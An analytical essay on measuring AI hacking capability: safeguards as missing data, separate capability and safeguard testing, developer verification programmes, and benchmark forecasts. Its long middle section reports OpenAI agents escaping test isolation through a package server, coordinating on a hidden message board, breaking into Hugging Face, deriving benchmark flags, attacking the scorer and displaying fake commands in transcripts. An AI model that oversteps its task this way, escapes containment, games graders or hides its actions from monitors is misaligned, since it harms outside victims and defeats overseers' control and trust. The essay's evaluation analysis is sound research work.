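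Treating the 73.1% as what any customer can do with Opus 4.7 would err toward overstating the public product's danger. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI summed up this distinction between capability and risk: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." But the capability available to customers is not fixed at zero either, because safeguards can fail, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out every general way around them.

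Confusing the two can even reverse a trend. Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. Anthropic first tried its new ones on Opus 4.7, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. A tester with an ordinary account would have seen apparent hacking ability collapse from one version to the next. But Zvi, reading Anthropic's own test results in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the two models similar at cyber tasks and Opus 4.7 better in general.

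The next version had a milder form of the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that without safeguards the model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests, and that with safeguards it performed about the same. Someone who tested only the public versions would have concluded that Anthropic's models had stopped improving at hacking.

### Refusals as missing data

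A tester who wants to estimate full capability should treat a refusal as a missing result. Suppose a model faces 100 tasks, solves 30, fails 10 and refuses 60. Its score is 30% if the tester counts refusals as failures, but 75% (30 out of 40) if the tester leaves them out.

Neither number is a reliable estimate of the model's score without the safeguards. The model might have failed all 60 of the refused tasks or solved all of them, so that score could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. Each refusal widens the range. If a model refuses every task, its true score could be anything from 0% to 100%.

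The refused tasks are probably harder than the others, so the 75% likely overstates what the model could do on the whole set. A filter has more chances to intervene in a long attempt. If it has a 1% chance of stopping the model at each turn, an attempt of 30 turns gets to the end 74% of the time and an attempt of 300 turns only 5% of the time. The tasks that aren't refused are then mostly short ones, which tend to be easier.

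A filter can also bias the result downwards. If it is most likely to block attempts when a working exploit starts to emerge, it removes those that were about to succeed and leaves those that were making no progress. CAISI's method of filling in missing scores takes each task's difficulty into account, so it could correct for the first bias but not for this one, where the missing results depend on how well the model was doing. A tester can at least publish the number of refusals next to the score and say when in each attempt they happened.

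### CAISI's two sets of tests

CAISI avoided most of these problems in its July assessment of GLM-5.2 by testing capability and safeguards separately.

| Test | Setup for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Setup for GLM-5.2 | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on ExploitBench and CTF Archive | Filters off, refusal training on | Downloaded weights, refusal training on | Something close to full capability |
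| 30 openly malicious requests | Public configuration | Downloaded weights, no added filters | Willingness to answer |
| 10 ExploitBench tasks | Public configuration | Downloaded weights, no added filters | How long the model works before it refuses or a filter stops it |

The capability scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 therefore come from versions that ordinary customers cannot use, and these scores overstate how dangerous the public versions are.

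These scores may still understate the models' full capability, because CAISI tested every model with its refusal training intact. If that training made Opus 4.8 decline some tasks, its score is too low and the estimate is slightly optimistic. Refusals probably lowered GLM-5.2's score less, since it never refused in the ten exploit-development tasks. The American models' true lead over GLM-5.2 may therefore be somewhat larger than the gap in scores.

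The safeguard tests have the opposite limitation, because they contain almost no information about skill. In the ExploitBench version, CAISI counted how many messages a model completed, out of a maximum of 300, before it refused or a filter blocked it. A model can complete all 300 without achieving anything. The average is also ambiguous. An average of 150 could mean that the filter stopped every attempt halfway, or that it stopped half the attempts immediately and let the rest run to the end, which would give an attacker full use of the model on half the tasks.

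Mythos Preview appears only in the capability tests, so CAISI's assessment is good evidence of what the model could do but doesn't show what a user could get from it.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers rather than using Z.ai's hosted service. It warns that results from the hosted service might differ, especially in tests of safeguards, since a host can add its own filters. CAISI's results apply to an attacker who downloads the model, which is the most important case for an open-weight model. SaferAI tested the model through a public interface and also found no refusals, so the difference seems to have been small for this kind of task.

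### Relying on the developer's own tests

Most outsiders cannot ask a developer to switch off its filters, so they take scores from the developer's system card and need to know which version of the model produced each one. The Opus 4.8 card mentions several snapshots from training and a "helpful only" version without any safeguards. Unless otherwise noted, its results come from the final snapshot with safeguards. A reader who doesn't check this could easily compare one model's capability with safeguards to another's without them.

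A system card is most useful when it reports results for both the helpful-only version and the fully trained one. Anthropic's card for a later model, Claude Opus 5, does this for online influence campaigns, and the same method would work for hacking. The helpful-only version was far from able to run such a campaign by itself, and the fully trained version refused. An outsider could not have told from the refusal alone whether the model had a dangerous skill. The helpful-only result makes that unlikely, provided that Anthropic worked hard enough to get the best out of that version.

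Outsiders still depend on the developer's choice of tests and on its effort at elicitation. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 4.8 evaluations itself.

### Claude Fable 5 as a stand-in for Mythos 5

Evaluators can also get around a restriction by testing a public version of the restricted model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. It described them as the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. *Same model, different safeguards* (Nachez) describes the safeguards as a layer, separate from the weights, that Anthropic applies while the model is running.

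If that is right, Fable 5 should be a nearly perfect stand-in for Mythos 5 wherever the safeguards don't interfere. Epoch AI tested Fable 5 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and it solved 87% of the first three tiers and 88% of the fourth. Mythos 5 would probably score about the same.

The assumption fails for hacking because when Fable 5's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic also ran cyber tests in a mode that blocks such requests without passing them on. Fable 5 made no progress in these tests, though nobody tried to get around the filters. A tester who gave Fable 5 exploit tasks and ignored the notices would largely be measuring Opus 4.8, and would underestimate Mythos 5.

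Anthropic adds that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback, and that in those sessions it performs essentially as well as Mythos 5. A security tester can't infer from this how often their own sessions would trigger a fallback. Most people do not use a chatbot to write exploits, so a filter could catch every hacking session and still leave 95% of all sessions unaffected.

#### Whose score was it?

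These details help explain the column labelled "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)" in the table Z.ai published when it launched GLM-5.3. Opus 4.8 scored 40% on ExploitBench and Fable 5 scored 78%. If Opus 4.8 had handled every task in the Fable 5 run, the two scores would have been about equal.

The scores also limit how many tasks can have fallen back to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 handled a share f of the tasks at its usual 40% and Fable 5 got a perfect score on the rest, the combined score would be 40f + 100(1 − f), which equals 78 when f is about 0.37. So Opus 4.8 can have handled at most about 37% of the benchmark, and less if Fable 5 was not perfect on the rest. Public filters that stop all progress on offensive tasks would have caught far more than that.

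The 78% is therefore probably the underlying model's score with its cyber filters off, which effectively makes it a score for Mythos 5, though Axios and others reported it as Fable 5's. The label hardly matters for comparing GLM-5.3 with the best American model at full capability, but the number greatly overestimates what the public can get from Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had its own filters, so even 40% would be too high for an ordinary account.

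The model names are also easy to confuse. Epoch AI's newsletter called Fable 5 the public version of "the Mythos model" whose cyber capabilities Epoch AI had just analysed, but that analysis covered Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model, so comparing Fable 5 with Mythos Preview means comparing different models. The confusion does little harm here because Anthropic says that users will find Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases.

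### Changes that leave no trace

When a model visibly refuses, the tester at least knows that something is missing. Other measures can lower a score without any refusal appearing in the log. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic experimented during Opus 4.7's training with ways to reduce its cyber skills in particular. If the training removed the skills, a low score accurately measures the model's full capability. If it only made the model less inclined to use them, more elicitation might bring them back, and the score understates what the model can do.

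jcmunera calls the ten-point gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on CyberGym intentional. That goes further than the evidence, because Mythos Preview was the stronger model in general and would probably have led anyway.

The security company Hacktron could not explain a low score for Opus 4.8. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini ran eight models, one at a time, in the same system for finding vulnerabilities. The target was Fider, a small web application whose maintainers had released fixes for 15 known flaws after the models' training data ended. The models had no internet access. Opus 4.8 found 6 of the flaws, GLM-5.2 found 7 and DeepSeek V4 found 8. On Hacktron's weighted score, Opus 4.8 got 46%, while Anthropic's older and cheaper Sonnet 4.6 got 77%.

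Pedhapati and colleagues speculate that hidden safeguards may have interfered with Opus 4.8, or that its longer reasoning may have led it to discard correct findings. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. It covered only 15 flaws in one small application, so a difference of one or two could also be luck, though the gap to Sonnet 4.6 is less likely to be. Repeating the test from an account with fewer filters would have helped identify the cause. If Opus 4.8 had then overtaken Sonnet 4.6, the safeguards would be the likely reason for its lower score in the original test.

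Hacktron sells the system it used, so it has an interest in showing that the choice of system matters more than the choice of model. Its complaint about hidden safeguards is still reasonable. It considers Fable 5's open blocking less of a problem because customers can see it and plan around it.

Anthropic announced in Fable 5's system card that, in a narrow set of cases involving frontier AI development, it would alter requests or steer the model without telling the user. After strong objections, it dropped the plan within 48 hours, and users now see every fallback. The plan did not cover hacking, but if a developer did the same for cyber requests, a tester would see the model try and fail, and would have no reason to suspect anything other than a lack of skill.

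Safeguards can also change after a test. Since they are separate from the model's weights, a developer can tighten or loosen them without training a new model or changing its name. Anthropic said at the launch that it would refine Fable 5's filters to catch fewer harmless requests, and it later temporarily suspended access to both models. A measurement of available capability should therefore include its date. Rerunning a fixed set of tasks every few weeks can reveal unannounced changes, provided there are enough attempts to tell a real change from chance variation.

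### Who gets a version with fewer safeguards

A tester can sometimes get permission to do more. According to Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, as it stood in July, the company blocked some activities for everyone, including writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk. It blocked others by default, including exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive security tools, but customers with a legitimate defensive purpose could apply to its Cyber Verification Program to have those blocks lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, an announcement of a security product for businesses, refers customers to the same programme.

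Under these rules, one model had at least three levels of capability: what an ordinary customer could get, what an approved customer could get, and what the model could do without safeguards. A benchmark run from an approved account measures the second. The result might be close to the model's full capability on ExploitBench but well below it on a simulated attack that ends with stealing a company's data.

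Anthropic tied each approval to one organisation's account, and the programme did not cover customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. The same company could therefore have got different results from the same model, depending on which service it used.

Three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, replaced this single level in October. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individual researchers can get only Defense, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review each new applicant for Specialized Access. Ordinary users can still look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but the filters may interrupt tasks such as checking whether an exploit works.

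The programme is for defenders and covers security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A nonprofit that wants to run a public benchmark and publish the score does not clearly qualify. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time. Wang and colleagues could test GPT-5.5 without its filters only because OpenAI had approved the team.

Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access to their models, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). This can include access to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, which could let an evaluator finish CyberGym on a model like Opus 4.7. Evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules, so others may not learn the score.

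## The Hugging Face intrusion: could an unreleased model's abilities have been foreseen?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders knew nothing about the model that carried out most of the attack. They could not look up its scores, whereas a tester whose requests Opus 4.7 refuses can still look up that model's scores. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable pre-release model" had attacked Hugging Face's systems while being tested on ExploitGym, the exploit benchmark. A day later, Epoch AI argued that published benchmark results had already made such a capability unsurprising.

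### How a test reached another company

OpenAI runs ExploitGym with its filters off so that the results reflect full capability. Each agent, a copy of a model working with tools, gets its own isolated virtual computer. In July these computers had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through Artifactory, an OpenAI-hosted package server that could reach the internet.

That server was the weak point. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent in training left a note there on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet, and around then an OpenAI team noticed some of the notes and the forbidden access. In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the evaluation, but the on-call responders advised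 them that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the holes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

Within a day, agents had found a new way to leave each other messages and a new way to reach the internet. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset. The next day, agents combined credentials with previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July.

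When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible for the attack. It named two possibilities, a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. The model mostly responsible was an unreleased OpenAI model that nobody outside the company could have named. Nobody connected the attack to OpenAI until 20 July, when OpenAI did so itself after an alert about activity in its own network.

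### What the later accounts changed

OpenAI explained in an update on 28 July that the "pre-release model" was a research prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

The July accounts also left out how the agents cooperated. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI first disclosed the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August. Between 29 July and 16 August, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in total at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and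 collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of the internal model and 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

In its first account, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. The later timeline shows that the team's alert came six days after Hugging Face ended the intrusion.

The accounts still differ on the purpose of the intrusion. OpenAI first wrote that the agents had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Both could be partly right, since an agent can copy solutions while looking for information about the scorer. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents reached was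 five datasets that seem to hold challenges and solutions from ExploitGym or CyberGym.

### Epoch AI's evidence and its dates

Epoch AI argues that people should have expected frontier models to be able to carry out the Hugging Face intrusion with their safeguards off. It cites five sets of tests showing that these models could find flaws in real software, turn them into exploits and chain those exploits together. It says the intrusion needed the same abilities, including the use of at least three unknown vulnerabilities. Epoch AI gives no dates for the results, but people could have used them to foresee the intrusion only if they were available beforehand.

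| Evidence | Models tested | Public before the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and others | Yes, in May |
| ExploitBench | Mythos Preview and others | Yes, in May |
| UK cyber ranges, spring results | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | Yes, by mid-May |
| UK cyber ranges, later results | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Unclear; public by 22 July |
| CyScenarioBench | Epoch AI names no model or score | Unclear |
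| FrontierCyber | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unclear; public by 22 July |

The results that were certainly public were for older models, which in OpenAI's case meant GPT-5.5. The benchmarks also didn't test much of what the agents did. ExploitGym and ExploitBench give the model a known flaw, but these agents found new flaws in live systems without seeing all the source code. The UK ranges have no active defenders.

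FrontierCyber, another of Irregular's benchmarks, fills the first gap. While attempting it, GPT-5.6 Sol discovered several zero-days in real targets, including widely used software and mobile devices. If Irregular published this result before 8 July, Epoch AI's case is strong for GPT-5.6 Sol. Otherwise, the case rests on older models doing narrower tasks.

No published test covered the internal model. Outsiders could still have reasoned about it, because a developer always has at least its best released model in-house. GPT-5.5's 120 exploits on ExploitGym therefore gave a lower bound in May on the abilities of whatever OpenAI was testing privately, but no upper bound. Anyone who had projected the abilities of OpenAI's next model from 2025 scores would probably have underestimated them, since Epoch AI's index puts both Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend.

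### Three predictions in one

To foresee the intrusion, someone would have had to predict that a model could carry it out, that it would try without being asked, and that OpenAI's test environment would fail to contain it. The benchmarks are evidence for the first of these predictions.

The benchmarks instruct the model to attack, so they reveal little about whether it would attack on its own initiative. A less skilled model might try more often than a more skilled one. Epoch AI mentions one relevant case, in which AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge. The model tried to get directly into the evaluation infrastructure and set off a security alert. This incident resembles the July events more closely than the benchmark tests do, though Epoch AI gives no date beyond saying that AISI had reported it "recently".

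ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its challenges are also impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Someone who knew about both AISI's case and the impossible tasks would have had a reason to expect trouble that they could not have found in any exploit count.

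Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. A few refused, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase took part.

A model's inclination to attack also depends heavily on the setup. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions, even though its skills were the same. Safe behavior in a public product is therefore poor evidence of how the same model will behave in its developer's laboratory.

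The third prediction is about the test environment. Siddik points out that a benchmark score gives no information about the containment around the model. In a separate case OpenAI disclosed, Irregular misconfigured a test environment it meant to keep offline, so the models could reach the internet without having to break out of isolation.

The agents' skill mattered in July, since they used a previously unknown flaw to get out. SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from earlier in 2026, measures whether models can escape from isolated containers, and a high score would have been a useful warning. But an outsider could not have learned from it that OpenAI's supposedly separate agents shared one package server. OpenAI knew that and had already seen agents misuse the server in May and June. Those earlier escapes were far better evidence about what happened in July than any published score.

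An example with invented numbers shows how much each kind of evidence can matter. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 45% chance that a model could carry out such an attack, a 20% chance that a capable model would try, and a 10% chance that it would escape its environment if it tried. The probability of an intrusion is then 0.45 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.9%. Excellent benchmark results might raise the estimate of capability to 90%, which would double the probability of an intrusion to 1.8%. If the analyst instead learns that agents have already escaped twice and raises the estimate of escape to 80%, the probability of an intrusion becomes 7.2%.

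### Had anyone predicted it?

Epoch AI wrote that earlier evidence had led it to expect this capability, but it published this after the attack and cited no earlier forecast of its own. In an analysis dated 11 June, it had put Mythos Preview's capabilities about seven months ahead of trend. That estimate supports Epoch AI's account of what it believed, but it was not a forecast that a model would break into a company. Epoch AI concedes that the exact details would have been hard to predict.

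There were vaguer warnings. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, and Siddik cites earlier forecasting work on related risks. None of these accounts cites anyone who predicted that a developer's own safety test would lead to an attack on another company.

Once the outcome of an attack is known, it is easy to pick out the evidence that pointed to it. If Hugging Face had repelled the agents, an analyst could have called that unsurprising too, citing equally accurate results such as the sharp drop in Mythos Preview's ExploitGym exploits when standard protections were on. A fair test of foresight would need a probability that somebody wrote down before 8 July, along with that person's forecasts for attacks that never happened.

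Epoch AI's narrower claim holds up fairly well against this objection. By June, public evidence gave good reason to think that a frontier model without safeguards could carry out serious attacks on real systems. That was enough to justify strongly isolating any test of such a model, even if a break-in seemed unlikely.

### When a model gets the answers another way

The agents also undermined the measurement OpenAI was trying to make. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out from public information how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the answer to any task without exploiting anything.

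The agents did not think that submitting the flags they had already derived would be enough. The published version of ExploitGym also checks whether the model used the intended flaw, and the agents went on to attack Hugging Face partly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's internal version had no such check, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting those flags.

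Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, use the incident in a classification of the ways in which answers reach a model. Four of their five types happen through training:

- **Direct:** the model has seen the test item itself.
- **Derivative:** it has seen the material from which someone wrote the item.
- **Temporal:** its training data include the outcome that the item asks it to predict.
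- **Distributional:** it has seen so many similar items that it can follow the pattern without the intended reasoning.

The fifth type is acquired contamination, where the model obtains the answer during the test. The answer may be in the test environment or on the open web, or the model may have to break out of its isolated environment to reach it. Keeping a benchmark secret prevents only direct contamination. Acquired contamination can differ from one run to the next, so the benchmark's creators can't rule it out for everyone who uses it.

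Deriving the flags was acquired contamination, and it did not require a break-in. The attempts to fool the scorer were grader gaming, which Angulo and colleagues, like CAISI, treat as a separate problem. Better isolation helps against acquired contamination, while a better scorer helps against grader gaming. The attack on Hugging Face breached isolation whether or not it produced any answers.

Suppose a model honestly exploits 250 of the 898 flaws and submits derived flags for another 150. Its score is then 45% instead of 28%. Anyone who uses that score to judge a similar, untested model will overestimate its skill at building exploits, which errs on the side of caution. But the model may have shown more dangerous skills while cheating than the benchmark could measure, so a spoiled score is not evidence that the model is weak.

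Cooperation between agents can also lower the score. Some agents deliberately risked or broke their own tasks to collect information for the others, and a scorer would record those runs as ordinary failures. The usual margin of error is also too narrow when hundreds of agents use each other's work, because it assumes that the runs are independent.

OpenAI's older results may already have included tasks solved without the given flaw. If its models had never solved 198 tasks, they had solved the other 700, or 78% of the benchmark, at least once. The creators' estimate implies that at most about 629 targets are exploitable through the given flaw. Either that estimate is too low, or the models solved at least 70 or so tasks another way, perhaps through a different flaw in the same program. The published scores exclude such solutions, so OpenAI's internal scores may not be comparable with them.

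Nobody has established whether the July cheating changed a score OpenAI reported. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the agents' final submissions, and many runs stopped before the agents settled on an approach.

Reading the transcripts is the usual way to catch cheating, but these agents had learned to display one command while running another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained such fakes. The fakes that investigators found were all small, obvious experiments, though better ones would have been harder to find. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to monitor the sandbox's boundary from outside and to publish those conditions with the score. Of 21 evaluation documents in which the model had some access to outside information, they found only one that fully reported any such control.

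### One intrusion and no success rate

During the incident, agents cooperated on a large scale on their own initiative, an ability that none of the five benchmarks had been shown to measure. They divided up the work, shared tools and passed unfinished projects to agents with more of their budget left. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Judging a group of attackers by a single agent's score is therefore likely to underestimate what the group can do.

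It also showed that such a group could get through the defences of a real company. skybrian's forum post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The attack might have gone further if many of the agents, including its main coordinators, had not stopped running early on 12 July, more than a day before Hugging Face locked the rest out. The investigators could not determine why those agents stopped.

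A single success proves that something is possible, but estimating a success rate also requires the number of attempts. The 700 attackers shared credentials and methods, so counting them as 700 attempts would be misleading. If the whole campaign counts as one attempt, a 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. OpenAI mentions other unsuccessful attacks but doesn't say how many. The public hears about successful attacks more often than failed ones, so a rate calculated from news reports would be too high.

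Collecting more incidents helps only if someone also counts the runs in which nothing happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, which would let them repeat a situation many times and measure how often the behavior occurs.

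Wijk and colleagues could not do that here, because OpenAI had shut the internal model down and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Most of the direct evidence of the model's abilities comes from agents that were helping each other. The evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol is similarly limited. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, but it did so by reproducing an exploit that had already worked, and the server denied its attempts to get broader access.

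## Forecasts for models not yet built: Cybench scores and the length of hacking tasks

Nobody is known to have quantified the risk of the Hugging Face intrusion in advance. Benchmark forecasts are easier to check afterwards, because the forecaster names a score and a date. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) predicted how well the best AI model of January 2026 would do on Cybench, the set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The researchers could know nothing about that model, so they based the forecast on the results of earlier ones.

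### From a release date to a score

Their method starts with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings of the best models had risen in a nearly straight line over time, so extending the line gives an expected rating for the best model on any future date. An S-shaped curve, similar to the one in Epoch AI's index, then converts the rating into a benchmark score:

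- rating = c × date + d
- score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × rating + f)))

The letters c, d, e and f stand for the numbers that best fit the past data. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the line only to models that were the best of their time, but fitted the curve to every model with a known score.

They compared six versions of the method. Some started from the computing power used in training instead of the release date. Some skipped the rating, or replaced it with a common factor, a single number that summarises a model's results across many benchmarks. To test each version, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted the method to the oldest group and predicted the scores of the best models in the next. They then added that group to the data and repeated the process for the remaining groups. The table gives the typical error in percentage points (the root-mean-square error, which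 gives large misses extra weight).

| Intermediate step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The common factor did best, but Pimpale and colleagues chose the Arena rating because almost every leading model had one. They used release dates instead of training compute because most developers had stopped publishing their compute figures.

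The 9.5-point error from the backtests is a weak guide to how far off a Cybench forecast might be. The backtests used six general question-and-answer benchmarks, none of which involved hacking or long chains of actions, and some of the forecasts were for only two months ahead.

For the Cybench forecast, the researchers ran 17 models in a simple harness that allowed 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. They used these results for a "low-elicitation" forecast. For a "high-elicitation" forecast, they added the best results published by others, who often used more elaborate harnesses.

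### Sixteen points too low

The forecasts for the best Cybench score in January 2026 were 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high elicitation. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. The high-elicitation forecast is the fairer comparison for a best published score, and it was 16 points too low. It implied that the best model's odds of solving a given task would be about 2 to 1, when they were actually about 4.6 to 1.

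This was an optimistic error, and Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might err in that direction.

The real score of 82% came roughly eight months earlier than the high-elicitation forecast implied. That forecast had Cybench scores reaching 66% in January 2026 and 90% around December 2026, and a curve of the same shape through those two points passes 82% in about July 2026.

The verdict would have been different a few months before. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks benchmarks relevant to an AI takeover, lists Cybench scores for two Claude models released in between:

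| Date | Forecast, read off the curve | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | about 50% | 38% (Opus 4.1) |
| Late September 2025 | about 56% | 55% (Sonnet 4.5) |
| November 2025 | about 61% | 82% |

The forecast looked too high in August but very accurate in September. The scores come from different set-ups, so the exact differences mean little, but a forecast that is right on one date can be badly wrong two months later.

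The forecast for 90% was probably wrong too. Its 95% interval ran from April 2026 to April 2029, extending more than two years after the predicted date but only eight months before it. Anthropic runs 35 of the 40 tasks that Zhang and colleagues collected, omitting the rest because of infrastructure constraints. On those 35, it reports 89% for Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were both released before April 2026.

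A model that solved all 35 tasks but failed the other five would score only 87.5% on the full set, though there is no sign that those five are unusually hard. The score for Opus 4.6 may also be less impressive than it looks, because *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the result with 30 attempts per task.

#### Was the jump real?

Cybench's tasks come from public competitions, so newer models may have seen some solutions in training. Irregular's chart includes downward corrections for this kind of contamination in some older models' scores. If the newer scores needed similar corrections and did not get them, the rise would look steeper than it was.

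Irregular's tasks are private, so contamination is unlikely to explain most of the rise. On the hardest tasks, which involve chaining several flaws or working out undocumented protocols, the leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular averaged over different models and harnesses at different times, and it attributes part of the improvement to better tools around the models.

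Pimpale and colleagues had warned of the most likely cause of their error. Nearly all their data came from models that had improved through larger training runs. With o1, OpenAI had just introduced a different approach, training the model to reason at length before answering, and the researchers wrote that this might invalidate their predictions.

They had also noticed that elaborate harnesses helped much less on Cybench than on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and suspected that few people had yet tried hard to get good Cybench results. Some of the 2025 rise may therefore be due to people trying harder.

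Neither explanation accounts for the paper's other forecasts. The paper predicted 87% on SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation, about 6 points above the best score at the end of 2025, which was 80.9% according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Reasoning models should have helped just as much on that benchmark.

Human forecasters made nearly the same two mistakes. Epoch AI describes a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, predicted scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast was 62% for Cybench, 20 points too low, and 88% for SWE-bench Verified, 7 points too high. The Cybench error was the largest among the survey's five benchmarks. Some respondents had wrongly expected developers to keep high hacking scores quiet to avoid scrutiny, which is an error about what companies would publish rather than what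 models could do.

Even a perfect Cybench forecast would have given no warning of the jump in April 2026, because Opus 4.6 had already saturated the benchmark.

### Measuring ability in hours

A time horizon avoids the ceiling at 100% by expressing ability as the length of the tasks a model can do. METR developed the method for software engineering. Researchers collect tasks of very different lengths and find out how long each takes a human expert. They run the model on all of them and fit a curve to its success rate:

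success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs to complete the task, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A hypothetical model with a horizon of 3 hours and a b of 1.26 would solve 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of nine-hour tasks.

The hours in a horizon measure how long a task would take a person. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that they don't measure how long a model can work unattended. For example, Anthropic describes a hacking task that Claude solved in 38 minutes and that would have taken a skilled person at least an hour.

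Horizons have tended to grow exponentially, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a simple mechanism for this. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model has a chance ε of failing at each, and one failure ruins the attempt. The chance of success is then (1 − ε)^n, which is 50% when n is about 0.69/ε. A model that fails 1% of steps has a horizon of about 69 steps. Halving the failure rate to 0.5% doubles the horizon to about 138 steps, though it would raise the score on a test of single steps by only half a percentage point. If training keeps halving the failure rate at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially.

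Real models can notice and repair some mistakes, so the formula is only a rough description. It predicts that the horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the horizon for 50%. This roughly matches the result in *BRIDGE* (2026), a study that estimates human task times from models' results, which found horizons of about 40 minutes at 80% and 2 hours at 50%. Horizons from two studies are therefore directly comparable only if both use the same threshold.

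#### How fast hacking horizons grow

An early hacking study, *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), put the best models' horizon at 6 minutes in mid-2025. Peters called it a rough research note, and the follow-up, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), lists the first study's limits, including that each model had a single attempt per task.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a larger study in spring 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports that it drew on seven benchmarks, including Cybench and CyberGym, and that ten professional hackers calibrated the human times for its 291 tasks. The two best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

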